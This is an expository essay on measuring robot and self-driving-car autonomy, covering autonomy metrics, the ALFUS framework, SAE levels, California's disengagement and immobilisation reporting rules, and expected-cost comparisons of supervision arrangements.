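The robots look identical if we count by distance, although A takes about eight times as much of its operator's time. The share of time is the most useful figure for planning staff. The share of trips suggests how many deliveries would still arrive if the connection to the operators failed. For safety, the crossings matter most. Baemin's 99.2% in Seoul leaves about 56 kilometres a month with human intervention, and the figure alone doesn't show where they were.

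Beer and colleagues describe a common measure of autonomy based on time, in which the robot's share and the person's share add up to 100%. Because the robot's speed and the operator's trust also affect this measure, they suggest also dividing the number of subtasks the robot completes by the total number. This ratio avoids rewarding a slow robot, but it depends on how the task is divided into subtasks. If a delivery consists of loading, driving, crossing, unlocking and returning, and a person does only the loading, the robot does 80% of the subtasks. Counting the drive as four separate blocks raises that to 88%, even though the robot does the same work.

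None of these measures shows whether the robot did the job properly. A robot could cross a road without help but drive in front of a bus. An evaluation therefore needs to count the tasks the robot completes successfully without help, and to report failures separately.

An evaluation also needs to weight failures by their cost. Suppose that, without help, robot A would get stuck on the pavement once in 1,000 trips, and sending somebody to fetch it costs $50. It would also make a serious mistake at one crossing in 10,000, at an average cost of $200,000. The expected cost per trip is then 5 cents for the pavement and $20 for the crossing. The pavement, which the robot travels alone, makes up 99% of the distance but only 0.25% of the expected cost.

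People already consider such differences when deciding whether to rely on a machine. In one experiment that Beer and colleagues describe, software estimated how many circles had flashed on a screen, and participants could accept the estimate or count for themselves. They relied on the software less when they lost more points for mistakes. In a flight simulator, trained crews caught more automation errors in critical functions, such as reaching the right altitude, than in communications.

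### Describing the setting

Beer and colleagues use the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to show how autonomy depends on the task and setting. It cleans a flat floor by itself but can't clean stairs. Someone also has to pick up toys beforehand, and to empty the dust bin and clean the filter.

*Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) describes the most thorough attempt to include the task and setting when measuring autonomy. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology sponsored the work, which focused first on military robots. The working group began by developing "levels of autonomy" but renamed its central idea *contextual autonomous capability*. If autonomy were judged only by how little human help a machine needs, a washing machine would rate as highly autonomous because it needs nobody during a wash, even though its job is simple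 and nothing unexpected happens inside the drum.

ALFUS therefore scores a robot on three scales:

- *Mission complexity* covers such things as the number of subtasks, the precision required, and how much the robot has to plan and coordinate with others.
- *Environmental complexity* covers terrain, weather, obstacles, traffic and radio interference.
- *Human independence* covers the share of the mission during which people interact with the robot, the share of the plan they make in advance, their workload and the kind of instructions they give. "Search this building" leaves more to the robot than a list of turns.

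One proposed measure of environmental complexity divides the number of choices open to a robot by the number that would work. In an empty field, every direction works, so the score is 1. If only one direction in five works, the score is 5, and if none does, it is infinite. But a wide bridge and a narrow one could get the same score, even though the narrow one is much harder to cross. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest adding a rating of how difficult the correct choice is to carry out.

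The three scores are more informative than their average. Huang and colleagues ask whether robots that score 5, 5 and 5, or 2, 5 and 8, or 7, 2 and 6 are comparable, since each set adds up to 15. The second robot does a simple job almost alone, while the third does a complicated job in an easy place, so a buyer who needed one could hardly use the other. The group generally agreed that a single number was too simple.

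Averages cause a similar problem within each scale. A robot with poor perception can't carry out sophisticated plans, however good its planning software is, so Huang and colleagues suggest using the lower of the perception and planning scores in such cases. They also intended to give important tasks more weight but had no guidelines for choosing the weights. For the time being, they gave every task a weight of one, so crossing a road would count the same as travelling along empty pavement.

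ALFUS also has no scale for how well the robot performs. The mission's goals are supposed to specify the required accuracy and safety margins, and Huang and colleagues discuss performance as a possible "hidden" fourth axis. Without that axis, two robots could get the same three scores even if one crashed ten times as often. The framework is a good checklist for describing a job but an incomplete measuring tool.

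#### Self-driving cars and surgical robots

The best-known levels of autonomy are those for driving in J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International. At levels 1 and 2, a person drives with help from the car. At level 3, the car drives but may ask a person to take over. At level 4, the car can bring itself to a safe stop without anyone taking over, and at level 5 it can drive this way anywhere a person reasonably could.

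Below level 5, the level means little without the *operational design domain*, the conditions the company designed the system for. A shuttle that circles a campus at 20 mph and a taxi that drives across San Francisco at night can both be level 4. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order to Adopt*, which contains the state's rules for testing self-driving vehicles, uses J3016's definitions. Under these rules, a company testing driverless cars must apply to change its permit if it wants to use a new type of road, drive at different hours or raise the maximum speed by more than 15 mph.

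The level doesn't show how often the car needs remote assistance either. A car could need remote advice at every junction and still be level 4, provided it could stop safely by itself. The standard helps work out who is responsible for driving, but it can't be used to estimate crash rates or staffing.

California also requires evidence from the intended domain. Under the separate rules for commercial service in California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a company must identify the domain and certify that its cars are designed not to drive themselves outside it. It must normally test them for at least 50,000 miles throughout that domain. Even with no failures, that distance would give 95% confidence only that failures happen less than once in about 17,000 miles. At that rate, a fleet that drives four million miles a week could still have up to 240 failures a week. The mileage requirement is therefore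 only a minimum, and the company must also submit a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that its vehicles are safe enough.

Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed six levels of autonomy for surgical robots in *Science Robotics* in 2017. At level 0, the robot only follows the surgeon's movements. At level 1, it guides or steadies the surgeon's hand. At level 2, it does a specific task alone, such as sewing a row of stitches after the surgeon has chosen where they go. At level 3, it proposes plans and the surgeon selects or approves one. At level 4, it makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision, and at level 5 it does the whole operation.

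This scale ranks robots mostly by who makes the medical decisions, which is sensible when a doctor is legally responsible for them. But a robot that stitches a straight cut in skin and one that stitches a moving, slippery bowel would both be at level 2. The level also leaves out how often the surgeon has to step in and how the patients recover.

#### Measuring the team

In *Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction*, Fong, Kaber and colleagues proposed measurements that researchers could use for many mobile robots, rather than a way to rank the robot. They wanted to find out how much effort the person and the robot each put in, which robot competitions often didn't measure. In simulated search and rescue, for example, teams scored points for finding victims and lost points for penalties, whether the person or the robot had done the work.

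For navigation, proposed measures include the share of journeys completed, the time taken, the number of interventions per hour, how long each intervention lasts, and whether it works. Another is the ratio of operator time to robot time. If an operator spends five minutes entering a route and the robot then drives for an hour, the ratio is 1 to 12.

Fong and colleagues also divide the time a robot waits for help into four parts: delivering the request, noticing it, understanding the situation and carrying out the solution. If a robot waits 40 seconds and the operator takes 25 of them to notice the request, a faster network would save very little time, and a louder alert or more staff would help more.

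An evaluation can also measure whether the team uses the right level of autonomy. An experimenter can set up a problem that the robot can't solve alone and check whether the operator takes over. Success rates can miss this, because a team might finish the task despite using the wrong mode for most of it.

The evaluator still has to decide which of these measures matter most. Fong and colleagues doubted that any one set of measures could cover every use of robots. Their measures are easiest to compare when two robots do the same task in the same place, and the place can matter a lot. Beer and colleagues cite a study of failure records from 15 mobile robots, in which robots working in the field failed about ten times as often as those used for research. A laboratory result may therefore be a poor guide to how much help the same robot will need outside the laboratory.

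### Disengagements

For years, the main public measure of human help for self-driving cars was the number of *disengagements* in California, meaning occasions when a person or the system switched off the automated driving. Critics and companies both used these figures, but it was unclear which events they included.

In a letter to Waymo, Senator Markey (2026) said it was unclear why two accounts of how often people intervene in its vehicles' driving differed so much. Waymo reported 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles of driving in 2020, or roughly one every 30,000 miles. In 2021, however, Reuters reported that an anonymous former Waymo remote operator said he had to "disengage" the system and intervene about 30 times a day. At that rate, one person working 230 days a year would intervene 6,900 times.

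The operator's account is an allegation from one unnamed person, and it doesn't prove that Waymo broke the rules. Differences in definition could account for the whole gap:

- *Advice may not count.* California Code of Regulations' *Section 227.02*, as it stood in 2024, considered a car to be in autonomous mode whether or not a person was actively supervising it. If the same applied in 2020, a car that received advice and kept driving itself had not disengaged.
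- *Unnecessary takeovers may not count.* California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives the old definition. It covered cases where the technology failed or where safety required someone to switch it off. A company could leave out a takeover if it concluded that the car would have been fine.
- *Other places don't count.* The reports covered only public roads in California, while Waymo's driverless taxi service in 2020 was in Arizona.
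- *The dates may differ.* The operator may have been describing a period other than 2020.

For example, an operator might help cars in Arizona 22 times in a day, advise cars in California six times and ask for two cautious takeovers there. Those 30 interventions might include no reportable disengagements. But a company that failed to report disengagements would have the same gap between the two counts, so nobody can tell from them whether Waymo's figure was right.

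California's DMV has itself described the old rule in two ways. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department writes that companies had to report *any* deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, which is much broader than the definition in the Assembly's paper. If companies also read the rule differently, a careful company that reported every deactivation would have looked worse than one that reported only emergencies.

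Publishing the figures could also discourage caution. A company can lower its rate by improving its software, but also by choosing easier roads or telling its test drivers to wait longer before they take over. The California DMV says in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) that the figures were not meant for comparing companies. The figures also left out commercial service, so they covered a shrinking share of the driving that affects the public. Waymo alone drove 32.3 million miles with passengers in California between 2023 and September 2025.

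### What California counts now

California abolished disengagement reports in new rules that it approved on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says some provisions took effect immediately and others would do so over the next few months. Besides crashes, companies now have to report the following.

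| Report | What counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | A test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably | Takeovers out of caution |
| Immobilisations | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane, and someone has to retrieve it or drive it | Waits that end when remote advice gets the car moving |
| Hard braking, during testing | The car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Slower roads, including most streets outside schools |
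| Miles travelled | Driving in testing and commercial service | How difficult the miles were |

The department dropped disengagements from the reports because it thought they gave no meaningful insight into safety. It argues that the new reports will focus on real failures instead of cautious decisions. This is a reasonable way to avoid discouraging caution, and including failures and immobilisations in commercial service is a clear improvement. Reports of immobilisations must also include how long the car was stuck, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether other cars from the same company were stuck at the same time. Regulators would want all of this information after an event like the San Francisco blackout.

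But most of the long stops in that blackout might not count as immobilisations, because people had to move only a small share of the cars manually. On a literal reading, a car that waited ten minutes for an answer and then drove off was not immobilised. The Assembly's paper still uses the blackout as an example of immobilisation, so the department may need to clarify the rule.

"Malfunction" may also not cover software that runs normally but makes a bad judgement. Suppose a test driver brakes because the car is about to pass a stopped school bus. If the company decides nothing malfunctioned, the public may lose a record of one of the most important kinds of mistake.

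The new reports don't include the number of remote assistance requests either. The safety case has to describe what prompts a request, how quickly people respond, and the average and maximum latency, but that doesn't show how often requests occur. A regulator could require the number of requests without discouraging companies from using remote assistance if it also collected the number of cases in which a car should have requested help but didn't.

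Robot-learning researchers don't have a common rule for reporting interventions, so their success rates are hard to compare. Reporting successes with and without help separately would be a simple improvement. If a robot completes 95 of 100 attempts but a person corrects it during 30 of those 95, its success rate is 95% with help and 65% without. The first figure might matter in a factory with someone standing nearby, but a home without a technician would need the second.

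### Comparing expected costs

After measuring effort and failures, an evaluator still has to decide how much autonomy is appropriate. In 2000, Sheridan and Parasuraman proposed using *expected value*, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. They applied it to choosing whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The calculation uses how often dangerous situations arise, how often the person and the machine would each miss one or raise a false alarm, and how serious each mistake would be.

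The same approach can be extended to the whole division of work by adding the cost of human effort:

Expected cost = E + pL

The evaluator calculates the expected cost per task, *E* + *pL*, for every practical arrangement and compares the totals. Here *E* is the cost of human effort per task, *p* is the probability that the person and robot together fail (one minus their joint reliability), and *L* is the average cost of a failure.

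Suppose a robot carries goods down a warehouse aisle that is closed to people. If it fails, it knocks over some boxes, and tidying up costs $50. The same robot also crosses a road outside a school. Most failures there would only hold up traffic, but a few would injure someone, so the average failure costs $50,000. The failure rates below are invented, and they are the same in both places to show the effect of the cost of failure. Labour costs $30 an hour.

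| Arrangement | Human effort | Failures per 100,000 | Cost in the aisle | Cost at the school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | None | 10 | $0.005 | $5.00 |
| Remote assistance when the robot asks | $0.01 | 5 | $0.013 | $2.51 |
| A person watches and can stop it | $0.25 | 2 | $0.251 | $1.25 |
| Teleoperation | $0.50 | 4 | $0.502 | $2.50 |

The robot should work alone in the aisle, because even a cent's worth of remote assistance costs more than the damage it prevents. At the school, paying someone to watch every crossing is worthwhile. Teleoperation takes the most effort in both places but isn't the safest, because in this example the person and robot together catch more mistakes than a person doing everything.

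Remote assistance is the cheapest arrangement when a failure costs between $200 and $8,000, as it might on a quiet side street. The robot therefore doesn't have one correct level of autonomy, and a company could reasonably use three arrangements on a single delivery route.

The answer also changes if the person or the robot performs differently. Someone who has watched hundreds of uneventful crossings may become less attentive. If the team then fails more than about 4.5 times in 100,000 instead of twice, watching costs more than remote assistance at the school crossing. Remote assistance also becomes the cheapest arrangement there if better software cuts failures in every arrangement to a tenth, at 26 cents against 35 cents for watching. The company would therefore need to repeat the evaluation when the software improves, because the answer can change.

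When the stakes are high, it is sometimes better to let the robot decide. Suppose a robot has to decide in fog whether a road is safe to cross, and it is unsafe one time in ten. The robot's laser misses one danger in 1,000 but causes a needless wait at 20% of safe crossings. An operator with only a video picture misses three dangers in 1,000 but causes a needless wait at 5% of safe crossings. Each wait costs 10 cents. If a missed danger costs $50, the operator's mistakes cost slightly less on average (2.0 cents per crossing, compared with 2.3 for the robot). If a missed danger costs $50,000, the robot's mistakes cost about $5 per crossing and the operator's about $15, because the robot's lower miss rate now matters more than its extra waits.

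The comparison should also include other ways of doing the task, since one of them may be the best solution. If the robot's time is worth $2 an hour, a three-minute detour that avoids the school costs 10 cents, which is less than any of the ways to cross. Waiting until the children are indoors might be just as good.

#### Where the calculation can go wrong

The failure rates are the hardest numbers to get. To be 95% confident that a team fails less than twice in 100,000 crossings, an evaluator would need to see about 150,000 crossings without a failure. Simulations and near misses can provide some evidence sooner, but that evidence has its own uncertainties, so trying a range of failure rates is better than relying on one estimate. In the aisle, having the robot work alone would still be cheapest if it failed three times as often in every arrangement, so a rough estimate is enough. At the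 school, the choice between watching and remote assistance depends on how attentive people remain, so attentiveness is worth measuring carefully.

An average cost also doesn't work for failures that happen together, as in the blackout. The evaluator has to treat them as one large failure with its own probability and cost.

The company pays the supervisor, but a child outside the school bears the risk. If the company counts only its likely legal bills, it will choose too much autonomy. Many people would also refuse to trade a child's injury against wages at any price. One answer is to set a maximum acceptable risk and then choose the cheapest arrangement that meets it. Someone must still decide what risk is acceptable, but this approach makes that decision public instead of hiding it in a dollar figure.

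For someone who enjoys steering their own robot arm, E could even be negative, at least until they get tired.

### What an evaluation should report

A useful evaluation would include:

- **The task and setting.** Where the task starts and ends, the conditions in which the robot worked, and any routes or jobs it avoided.
- **The division of work.** Who makes each important decision, and what the robot does if nobody answers.
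- **Results for easy and difficult events separately.** The number of attempts, successes without help, successes with help and failures, so that operators can calibrate their trust to each situation.
- **Every kind of intervention.** Advice, cautious takeovers, necessary takeovers, remote driving and physical recovery, with the number of each, how long they lasted and how long the robot waited.
- **All the human hours.** Watching, standing by, setting up, labelling data, cleaning and repairs, as well as answering requests.
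- **The cost of failures.** How serious they were, who bore the harm, and how many happened without the robot asking for help.
- **The uncertainty.** A range for each failure rate, and how far it would have to change before a different arrangement became better.
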